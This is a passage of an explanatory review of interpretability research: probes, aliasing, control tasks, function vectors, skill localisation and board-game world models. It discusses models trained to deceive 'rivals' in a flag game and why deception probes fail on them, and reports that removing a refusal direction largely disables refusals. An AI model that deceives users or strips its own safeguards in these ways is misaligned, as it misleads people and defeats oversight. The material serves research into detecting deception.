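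Fitting linear and non-linear probes to the same activations gives more direct evidence. *PoolBench* (2026) did this for a range of concepts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. On the concepts where linear probes did badly, including some syntactic ones, the non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, also scored close to chance. Non-linear encoding was therefore probably not the main reason the linear probes failed, unless it was too complicated for the small networks as well.

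In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed function vectors, which are the average difference between a model's activations on prompts with worked examples of a task and on prompts without them. Adding such a vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task, such as giving a word's opposite. In ten of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the model's own output step, applied to its earlier layers, rarely found the correct answer. A small neural network could decode the answer in five of those ten, but every decoder tested failed in the other five.

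Those five cases look like skill without an encoded proposition, but Nadaf suggests that the vectors simply carry instructions for a computation rather than its answers. The instruction "give the opposite", like those in Pavese's programs, is neither true nor false, so a probe for true propositions would be the wrong tool for finding it.

A feature can also be hard to read with a linear probe even if it has its own direction. If a model stores more features than it has neurons, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so a weighted sum meant to read one feature also picks up some of the others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore distinguishes representing a feature linearly from accessing it linearly, and proves that non-linear decoding can achieve more than linear decoding. But even with linear decoding, the number of features can grow exponentially with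 the number of neurons, so having few neurons alone doesn't force a model to use codes that linear probes can't read.

### A probe fitted to the wrong label

Sometimes a feature looks non-linear only because researchers have described it badly. Linear probes on an Othello-playing network reached at most 75% accuracy when researchers labelled the stones "black" and "white", but 99% when they relabelled them "mine" and "yours". The wrong label can be harder to notice with a lie detector, because a probe may pass every test on honest examples.

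In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had language models play the access-flag game. The system prompt contains the flag, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The user supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with a single letter. The code changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which letter the model is about to produce.

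Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it gave rivals a false answer on every trial tested. At the last layer, a linear probe for the flag, fitted only to conversations with allies, then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals across three training runs. A probe fitted to conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same test conversations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth from it.

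In conversations with allies, the flag always matches the prescribed answer. Labelling each conversation with the flag therefore gives the same training data as labelling it with the prescribed answer, so nothing in the data determines which of the two the probe will detect. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are always opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the flag and the prescribed answer must add up to 1. The probe that scored 0.006 for the flag scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

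Aliasing can also produce a true null result. Suppose the activations encode the flag f and the prescribed answer a equally strongly, with each coded as 1 or −1. In conversations with allies, f = a, so a probe fitted on those conversations with a penalty on large weights will weight the two equally, and its score will be proportional to f + a. With rivals, a = −f, so the score is always zero and the AUROC is 0.5, even though the activations contain a direction for the flag.

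More complicated features can cause the same problem. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses Samuel Marks's observation that models often have directions for the exclusive-or of two features. If researchers fit a probe for one feature only to examples that lack the other, the feature and the exclusive-or have identical labels. The labels differ only when the other feature is present. In a toy network, linear probes could read both, but the largest weight was about 13 for the exclusive-or and 4 for the plain feature. A fitting method that penalises large weights would therefore tend to pick the plain feature, which may explain why probes often still work on new data.

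Reversing the sign of Jayabahu's first probe would have corrected its scores for rivals but made its scores for allies wrong. The second probe could not have worked by adding up the asker and the answer, because the flag is their exclusive-or, so it must have used something else in the activations. The first probe also read the flag perfectly at some earlier layers and went wrong only later, which one would expect if the answer becomes more prominent as the model gets closer to producing it.

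Some models that gave rivals false answers did not have this effect on the probe. After the same training, a Llama and a Mistral model deceived rivals about half the time, and probes fitted only to allies still had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Each model gave every rival the same value, which was false whenever the flag had the other value, so it only looked like an unreliable deceiver. Jayabahu discovered this by calculating the deception rate separately for each value of the flag.

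### Refitting the probe

Researchers who compare several models or prompts often fit a new probe for each, which can create differences that have little to do with the model. In a simpler version of the game, in which the model answers with the digit itself, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. Jayabahu treated one instruction as the reference and fitted a new probe to the conversations with allies under each of the other fourteen. On conversations with rivals, these new probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. The probe from the reference instruction, applied unchanged, had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000.

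For the wording with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Both correctly classified every held-out conversation with an ally, so a developer with only honest examples would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

A newly fitted probe sometimes does better than an unchanged one. Jayabahu also designed a version of the game in which the model has to infer the flag. For example, the prompt might state that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the flag is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In one trained Gemma model, probes from the original game scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while newly fitted ones reached 1.000 by layer 24.

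### What the flag game leaves open

The prompt in the main experiments contains the flag, so the successful probe may have read a leftover copy of the input rather than a belief. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result. The inference version, in which the model has to infer the flag, partly addresses it. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, a mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a probe could read a stated flag by layer 4. The model seems to have inferred the flag in between. But no model reliably deceived rivals in this version, and three attempts to train one to do so failed.

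Mixed fitting used about twice as many examples as fitting on allies alone, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't caught deceiving anyone. The models answered with a single letter or digit, which is very different from the long conversations in which a model might mislead a customer.

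The experiments provide little evidence about whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Pushing the trained Gemma model's activations along the mixed probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. A stronger push on a Qwen model made 57% of its answers truthful when the flag was 1, but Jayabahu notes that the push might only have made the model more inclined to answer "1".

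Jayabahu's result shows that a probe that has worked on honest examples can fail on deceptive ones without the model having lost or hidden anything. Jayabahu doesn't claim that aliasing explains the below-chance scores other researchers have reported for truth and deception probes.

### When the probe does the work

Unlike a linear probe, a neural network can learn to multiply s and a, so using one as the probe would solve the exclusive-or problem. But its success wouldn't show that the model had combined s and a. The probe might have computed the flag itself, just as a classifier might recognise a discovered attack that the chess program has no variable for.

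In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They fitted probes to ELMo, an early language model, to predict whether each word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and fitted the same kind of probe to these labels. A probe can learn the random labels only by memorising which one goes with each word.

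| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. The large neural network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task but almost 22 points better on the random one, so its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

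In Nadaf's experiments, a control task ruled out six apparent discoveries. The probes seemed to decode objects' colours, with the right answer in their top ten predictions over 82% of the time, but their accuracy came from how often each colour occurred.

A control has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Probing via Prompting* points out that a representation may still contain information about random labels, so a high control score isn't always due to the probe itself.

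In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random labels, although other tests suggested that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control designed for a specific shortcut. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model when researchers patch them in. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and fitted control probes to the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

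*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) combines the two checks by subtracting the linear probe's selectivity from the neural network's. A negative result means that the network has mostly used its extra flexibility to fit spurious patterns. A clearly positive result is some evidence that the model encodes the feature non-linearly.

### Information that a reader can't use

An encrypted message contains its sender's plans, in the sense that someone with unlimited computing power could recover them. For anyone else it might as well be noise. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure of information that depends on the reader. For a family V of allowed predictors, the usable information that X provides about Y is

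I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction error that any predictor in V can achieve without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest after seeing X. The error for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the correct answer. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives the standard measure, Shannon's mutual information.

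If the four cases in the flag game are equally common, a predictor with no input does best by giving each value a probability of one half, and its error is 1 bit. A linear probe given s and a can do no better, so its usable information is 0 bits. If V also includes probes that multiply s and a, the error on the same activations can fall to almost zero, and the usable information is 1 bit.

Processing can't increase the Shannon information about a fact, but it can increase the usable information. Decrypting a message does this, and so does a network that turns a prompt into something a linear probe can read. In the queue version of Jayabahu's game, the prompt fixes the flag, but the linear probe could read it only after layer 16, once the earlier layers had made the information usable.

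This matters for premise 2 because a conversation may determine whether a reply is misleading, just as the two queues determine the flag. If the activations preserve the conversation, they contain that information in Shannon's sense, even if the model never works it out. Hewitt and Liang observe that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses nothing. Requiring that no probe could ever decode the proposition is therefore too strict a test for a skill without propositions, since even the reflex version of the green-sky model might fail it. A better test is whether the model has made the proposition easier to read than it was in the text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a suitable conditional measure, the usable information in one variable beyond what another already provides.

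### What a null result has to survive

Suppose a linear probe for "this reply will mislead the customer" has an AUROC of 0.5 on the bank's chatbot. The researchers should first check that the chatbot adapts its replies to its customers. If it gives everyone the same reply, which happens to mislead half of them, there is no skill to explain, as with the Llama and Mistral models that gave every rival the same value.

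Researchers also need examples that separate the label they want from features that correlate with it. If every misleading reply in the training data changes the subject, the probe may learn to detect changes of subject. The data should therefore include harmless changes of subject and misleading replies that stay on topic. An AUROC far below 0.5 would mean the probe is detecting something inversely related to the label, so it wouldn't count as a null result.

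The researchers should first check that the same kind of probe, trained on the same number of examples, can find something the chatbot must keep track of, such as whether the customer has asked about fees. If it can't, the method may be too weak. They should then repeat the search at other layers and tokens, and with non-linear probes. A non-linear probe's failure is stronger evidence of absence than a linear probe's, provided it had enough data to learn the pattern rather than memorise its training examples.

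A null result that survived all this would be good evidence that the chatbot doesn't encode the proposition in any simple form, but it wouldn't prove that the proposition is absent. The exclusive-or extends to any number of activations. For example, if three activations are each 1 or −1, their product can't be predicted from any two of them, so a probe that uses only pairs of activations would miss it. A layer with 4,096 activations has more than 11 billion sets of three, and the code could also use sets of four or five. For any finite set of probes of limited power, there is an encoding that all of them would miss.

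The chatbot can't use an arbitrarily obscure code, because its later layers have to decode whatever influences its reply. Researchers could make their probe as powerful as those layers, but such a probe might compute from the conversation that the reply was misleading, even if the chatbot never did. Making a probe more powerful strengthens a null result but weakens a positive one, so researchers have to decide how much computation a probe may do before its output stops being evidence about the model.

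## Where in a language model is a skill stored?

Researchers use a probe to test whether a model's activations encode a given proposition. They can also start from a skill, find the parts of the model it depends on, and check whether those parts encode anything that can be true or false. If a part supported the skill without encoding anything of that kind, there would be no reason to expect a truth probe to find it.

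### Grafting a skill onto another model

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, can change every weight in a model. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) wanted to know how few of these changes the new skill needs. They mainly used RoBERTa-base, a language model that fills in missing words, and fine-tuned it on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive.

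To find out, they took the original model and copied the fine-tuned values of a few weights into it, which they call grafting. A mask γ has a 1 for every weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight, so that

grafted weights = γ × fine-tuned weights + (1 − γ) × original weights.

Suppose a model has three weights, and fine-tuning changes them from (2, 5, 1) to (2.1, 7, 1.3). With the mask (0, 1, 0), the grafted model has weights (2, 7, 1).

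Copying the weights that changed most works badly when the mask selects very few of them, so Panigrahi and colleagues used those weights only as a starting point. They treated the mask's entries as adjustable numbers between 0 and 1 and briefly optimised them to reduce the grafted model's errors on the task, without training the weights any further.

A mask covering at most 0.01% of the weights, fewer than 8,500 of them, recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned model's performance. The average score fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on tasks about single sentences, and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks about pairs of sentences, such as judging whether one follows from the other. When the researchers trained one model on eight tasks together, the masks for different tasks barely overlapped, and grafting the weights for one task helped only with that task and similar ones.

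The grafted models also had confidence that matched their accuracy better than that of the fully fine-tuned models. On sentence pairs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 13.2 to 3.6 percentage points. The grafted models did at least five points better on text very unlike their training data. Ryle thought that a skilled person notices her mistakes and copes with new cases, so these results are signs of a skill rather than a habit.

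The result depends on the training method. After fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, small grafts worked well only if the researchers had penalised changes to the weights. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) reports that a refined way of choosing the mask performs similarly to the original on 12 language tasks.

A graft is a list of changes to weights, and no such change is true or false. In Cummins's terms, the model executes the graft but doesn't represent it. However, this also applies to the weights that make a model answer "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France, so it doesn't distinguish skills from facts. The graft's small size can also mislead, because fewer than 8,500 numbers can't contain the ability to read English, which the original model already had. They can only direct that ability towards a new task, and in doing so they may well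 produce activations that encode propositions about the text.

### Neurons that track the answer

In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) studied activations in RoBERTa's feed-forward networks, where each neuron computes one activation per token. To adapt the model to a task, they kept all its weights fixed and trained only a few vectors, which they placed in front of every text.

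They calculated each neuron's average activation at one of these added vectors. They then used each neuron as a classifier, labelling a review positive if the activation was above average and negative if below, or the reverse if that worked better. They call the most accurate neurons skill neurons.

A threshold on one activation is about the simplest linear probe. On one task, skill neurons reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the whole adapted model, but on another they reached only 56.0%, compared with 70.0%. Adding random noise to the activations of skill neurons also harmed the model's performance much more than adding it to those of randomly chosen neurons. Wang and colleagues think these neurons arose in the model's original training, partly because they classified texts better than chance even when the added vectors were random.

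Later studies suggest that some skills need more neurons than others. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024), probes for most tasks reached their best accuracy with at most 256 neurons, but tasks that test factual knowledge involved more. *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to open-ended writing and also found neurons that revealed unnoticed shortcuts in arithmetic.

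Despite its name, a skill neuron encodes something close to a factual claim. If its activation is high for positive reviews, a high activation for a hostile review is an error, and a belief probe could read that activation. But the activation encodes only a verdict on the review, and a film critic's verdict is different from her knowledge of how to judge films. The model's counterpart to that knowledge is in the weights that determine when the neuron activates.

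### A vector that starts a task

A language model that reads "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" will probably continue with "slow", even though it has no instruction to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the internal state that identifies the task. Their method has four steps.

1. They gave the model many prompts with correct examples of a task and averaged each attention head's output at the last token.
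2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer demonstrated the task and the model was less likely to answer correctly.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. They repeated this for every head and many tasks, selected the heads with the largest average effect, and added up those heads' average outputs for the task in question.

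The sum is the task's function vector. In GPT-J, it comes from only 10 of the model's 448 heads. Todd and colleagues tested the vector by adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers while the model read a prompt without any examples.

This raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and French translation, from 5.5% to 57.5%. It raised the average for the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights, from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can bring out. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

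Todd and colleagues say that a function vector "triggers the execution of a specific procedure" rather than performing the task itself. They compare it to a function reference in a computer program, which lets one part of the program call a routine defined elsewhere. Their evidence is that the vector has much less effect when they add it in the late layers, where the model has little processing left.

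The vector is also more than a list of likely answers. Passing the vector for opposites through the model's output step gives words such as "lesser", "wrong" and "negate", but the vector for French translation gives nonsense. A new vector built to match the top 100 words from the opposites vector had an accuracy of 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

Function vectors can be combined to some extent. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last item in the list", added the one for "give the capital of the first item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the last country in a list 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten examples in the prompt. The same method was only 6% accurate at translating the last word into French.

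### How general are function vectors?

Induction heads are a rival explanation of how models learn from examples in a prompt. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled induction heads and function-vector heads separately in 12 models and found that accuracy fell much further without the function-vector heads. Some heads score highly as both types. In models with over a billion weights, disabling induction heads while leaving these overlapping heads intact did about as little harm as disabling random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that function-vector heads also matter more than induction heads in models with newer designs, although those models rely more on induction heads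 than a standard model does.

Heads other than those Todd's method finds also carry tasks. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model reads sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and learns to add one to its own answers. A separate set of heads supplies the "+1", and each head contributes a different part of it.

Nadaf, who found vectors that worked although no decoder could read the answer, also found that the vectors worked best in early layers, while the answers became readable only in late ones, often 20 or more layers further on. One would expect this if the vectors carry instructions. Whether the prompts asked a question or used a formula such as "antonym(hot) =" made no detectable difference.

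This gap between steering and reading isn't universal. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that researchers can predict well which concepts they can steer by checking whether the model's own output step can decode them from its layers. Its explanation is that a vector must favour the target word to succeed. This may apply to vectors that push a model towards particular words but not to vectors that start a procedure, because the procedure's output depends on the rest of the prompt.

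### Commands and beliefs

A function vector is a direction in activation space, so a linear probe should be able to detect it if researchers label prompts by task. Yet the direction doesn't seem to be a statement. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe contrasted a man's shopping list with a detective's list of what the man buys. If both lists include butter but the man buys margarine, the detective's list is wrong, while the shopping list is not, because the man's mistake is in what he bought.

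Beliefs are like the detective's list, while function vectors are like the shopping list. If a model with the vector for opposites answers "quick" to "fast", it has performed the task badly, but the vector isn't false.

It can be hard to tell which kind of list researchers have found. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones.

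The direction could represent the command "refuse" or the claim "this request is harmful", which can be true or false. The models refuse nearly all harmful requests and few harmless ones, so the two labels almost coincide in the data, as the flag and the prescribed answer did in Jayabahu's game. With the direction added, a Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga and said that yoga could be dangerous, which favours the second reading.

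*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports experiments that identify a direction for harmfulness, distinct from the one for refusal. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgement of whether the request is harmful. A summary of the paper adds that a model may judge a request harmless and refuse it anyway. On this evidence, the remark about yoga was more likely an excuse that suited the refusal than a report of what the model had concluded.

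*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the distinction to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.16, so they are almost perpendicular. The evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgements is weaker. Steering along it reversed 33% of a Qwen model's replies, but a similar result for a Llama model disappeared in a stricter test. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for different types of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds and declining for lack of ability, although steering along any of them has much the same effect.

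A linear probe can therefore read both harmfulness and refusal, but only harmfulness looks like a belief. So a probe can decode part of what a model uses to exercise a skill even when that part isn't a proposition.

This supports a limited version of premise 2, because the command is only part of the skill. Shouting "Castle!" at a chess player works only if she knows how to castle. Similarly, the vector for opposites works only because the later layers can already produce opposites, and finding the vector doesn't show how they do it.

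The distinction also affects how researchers should look for misleading behaviour. The bank's chatbot might have a direction that works like the command "keep off the subject of fees". A probe fitted to true and false statements would probably miss this direction, because a command is neither true nor false, but a probe fitted to replies that avoid the subject and replies that don't might find it.

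### Does changing a skill show where it is?

Most of this evidence comes from interventions. Researchers change part of a model, see that its behaviour changes, and conclude that they have found where the model stores a skill or fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that this inference can fail.

They started from causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues had used to locate facts. A model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tower's name reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much the probability recovers. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

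If so, those layers should be the best place to replace the fact with a new one. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Edits at layer 6, the layer Meng and colleagues edited, were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing or strengthening a fact.

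Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing still shows which activations carry a fact while the model runs, but that this is a different question from where a change to the weights will work best. An edit in one layer may override information that the model picks up in several others.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) makes a similar point about truthfulness. Optimised edits to 16 randomly chosen attention heads often steered a model as well as optimised edits to the heads where researchers thought truthfulness was located. So the success of the edits to those heads was not evidence that truthfulness was located there.

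Grafting is open to the same criticism, and Panigrahi and colleagues' own results illustrate it. Training only RoBERTa's biases, the constants a network adds to its weighted sums, gave an accuracy of 92.4% on one sentiment task, about the same as training the whole model. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model and then grafted only the biases, they didn't recover the skill. Biases can therefore hold a skill that ordinary fine-tuning puts elsewhere. A successful graft shows that a small set of changes is enough to produce a skill, but it doesn't rule out other sets that would also work.

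One reply is that location affects how well an edit lasts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing which parts of a model to change when removing or replacing facts. Edits to the parts that look up facts held more reliably when the question was asked in a different form, and were harder to undo with further training. An edit elsewhere may leave the original fact in place and block only one way of retrieving it.

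Researchers can also test a part by disabling it. Disabling the heads in Yin and Steinhardt's study or Wang's skill neurons impairs the skill more than disabling random ones, which is evidence that the models normally rely on them. The criticism matters less for premise 2 than for model editing, because premise 2 concerns the form in which a model holds a skill, and the layer where a command is stored doesn't affect whether it can be true or false.

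### The training documents behind a skill

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead asked which training documents a skill comes from. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and 5 million documents sampled from the models' training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 that required simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

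Removing one document and retraining the model would show that document's influence directly, but it would be far too expensive to repeat 5 million times. Ruis and colleagues instead estimated how the log-probability of an answer would change if a document had slightly more weight in training. The standard formula for the influence of a document x is

I(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x).

Here ∇L(x) measures how the model's error on the document changes with each weight, ∇f does the same for the log-probability of the answer, and H describes how sharply the error on all the training data curves as the weights change. Suppose a model has a single weight, and increasing it reduces the error on the document (∇L = −2) and makes the answer more likely (∇f = 3). If H is 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. The influence is positive, so the document makes the answer more likely. With billions of weights,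 H is too large to compute, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it.

They then looked for the answer to each question among its 500 most influential documents.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The sample did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents outside the 500 most influential. The influential documents tended instead to show how to solve such problems. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of the 20 slope questions included code or a formula for calculating slopes.

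The same documents also tended to influence answers to different mathematical questions of the same type, even though the numbers differed. Answers to factual questions mostly depended on separate sets of documents. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the shared influence either.

The sample covered only a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the documents they did find were relevant, which supports their view. They also ignored the effects of fine-tuning and treated the attention layers as fixed, which could matter because attention heads carry function vectors.

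The study is good evidence that the models learned a general method instead of memorising answers, but much weaker evidence about the form in which they store the method. One influential document contained the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) as the answer to a question about slopes, and it is a true proposition that this formula gives the slope. Another contained a JavaScript function, which is a set of instructions. A model could learn from either and end up with a representation of the formula, a procedure that it merely executes, or both. Likewise, Charlie's know-how doesn't have to consist of sentences just because the light-bulb manual he reads does.

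Training data can also improve a model's skills without stating any facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trains models on abstract sequences generated by simple algorithms, and finds that this improves their later training on ordinary text, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) examines where in the model the useful structure lies, and finds that different types of sequence improve different abilities. These models might still encode propositions, but about the sequences themselves, such as which opening bracket matches a closing bracket.

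## When a network is skilled, which facts can be read from it?

Games and arithmetic are useful test cases for premise 2 because researchers know the rules and can label every example correctly. They can look for three kinds of content in a network. The state is what the skill works on, such as where the pieces stand on a chessboard. The plan is what the network will do over the next few moves. The rule or strategy is the general principle behind the moves, such as how a knight moves or when to attack. Dennett's chess program had an explicit state but no explicit rule about its queen. However, its programmers chose what it would represent, whereas training determines what a network represents.

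### Reading the board from an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour, so a single move can change much of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, and the network was never shown the board or the rules. After training, its preferred next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second network, whose training games never began with C5, had an error rate of 0.02% on games it had never seen.

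Li and colleagues then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%. Their error rate on the untrained network was still about 25%, so they weren't computing the board state by themselves.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) cut the linear probes' error rate to 0.4% by replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of two facts, whether the disc belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is, like the flag in Jayabahu's game.

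The network also uses the board it encodes, since changing a disc's colour in the activations changes its predictions to suit the altered board. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed as mistakes. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes with the change and 2.68 without it. For altered boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06 with the change. Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 mistakes just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

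A baseline that records who has played on each square and how long ago, but never changes a disc's colour, can match some of the probes' accuracy in predicting the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with such baselines, so that the network gets credit only for tracking the colour changes. It concludes that the case for an internal board is strongest with the labels "mine" and "yours".

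A network with a readable state doesn't always need all of it. Nanda and colleagues expected the correct board to appear in an earlier layer than the legal moves, but from about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appeared first. Most squares are full by then, and an empty square is likely to be a legal move, so simpler clues may be enough. Changing the encoded board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler clues.

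### Reading plans in chess and Sokoban

A chess engine normally searches through possible moves, as the program that kept making discovered attacks did. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a very strong engine, with its search switched off, leaving only the neural network that suggests moves. This network takes one position and produces a move in a single pass.

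In one of the researchers' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move, its activations should contain information about h4 while it is choosing the knight move. The network computes a separate vector for each square, so they could test this by replacing one square's activations with those from a slightly different position.

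Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands, h4 in this puzzle, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers set aside the first move's square and the square where the two positions differed, because both naturally matter. Among the remaining squares, the most important one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

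They also fitted a probe to predict where the third move would land. The probe multiplies activations at the first move's square by activations at each candidate square, so it isn't linear and could in principle compute an exclusive-or. Its accuracy reached 92%, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network, which suggests that most of the computation happens in the network rather than in the probe.

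One attention head seems to carry information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Zeroing one of its attention weights, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues chose their puzzles to make look-ahead likely. They started with 900,000 and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker for the rest. The study is good evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult tactical positions, but it provides little evidence about ordinary ones. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025)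 found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences the network acquired in training can override its look-ahead, so a plan in the activations needn't decide the move.

A simpler probe was enough for Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned by trial and error, without a built-in planner or an explicit model of how its moves would affect the boxes.

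They fitted linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. They got the labels by letting the agent finish each puzzle and recording what it did. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. Making the agent wait five steps before its first move made the predictions more accurate, as if it had used the time to plan.

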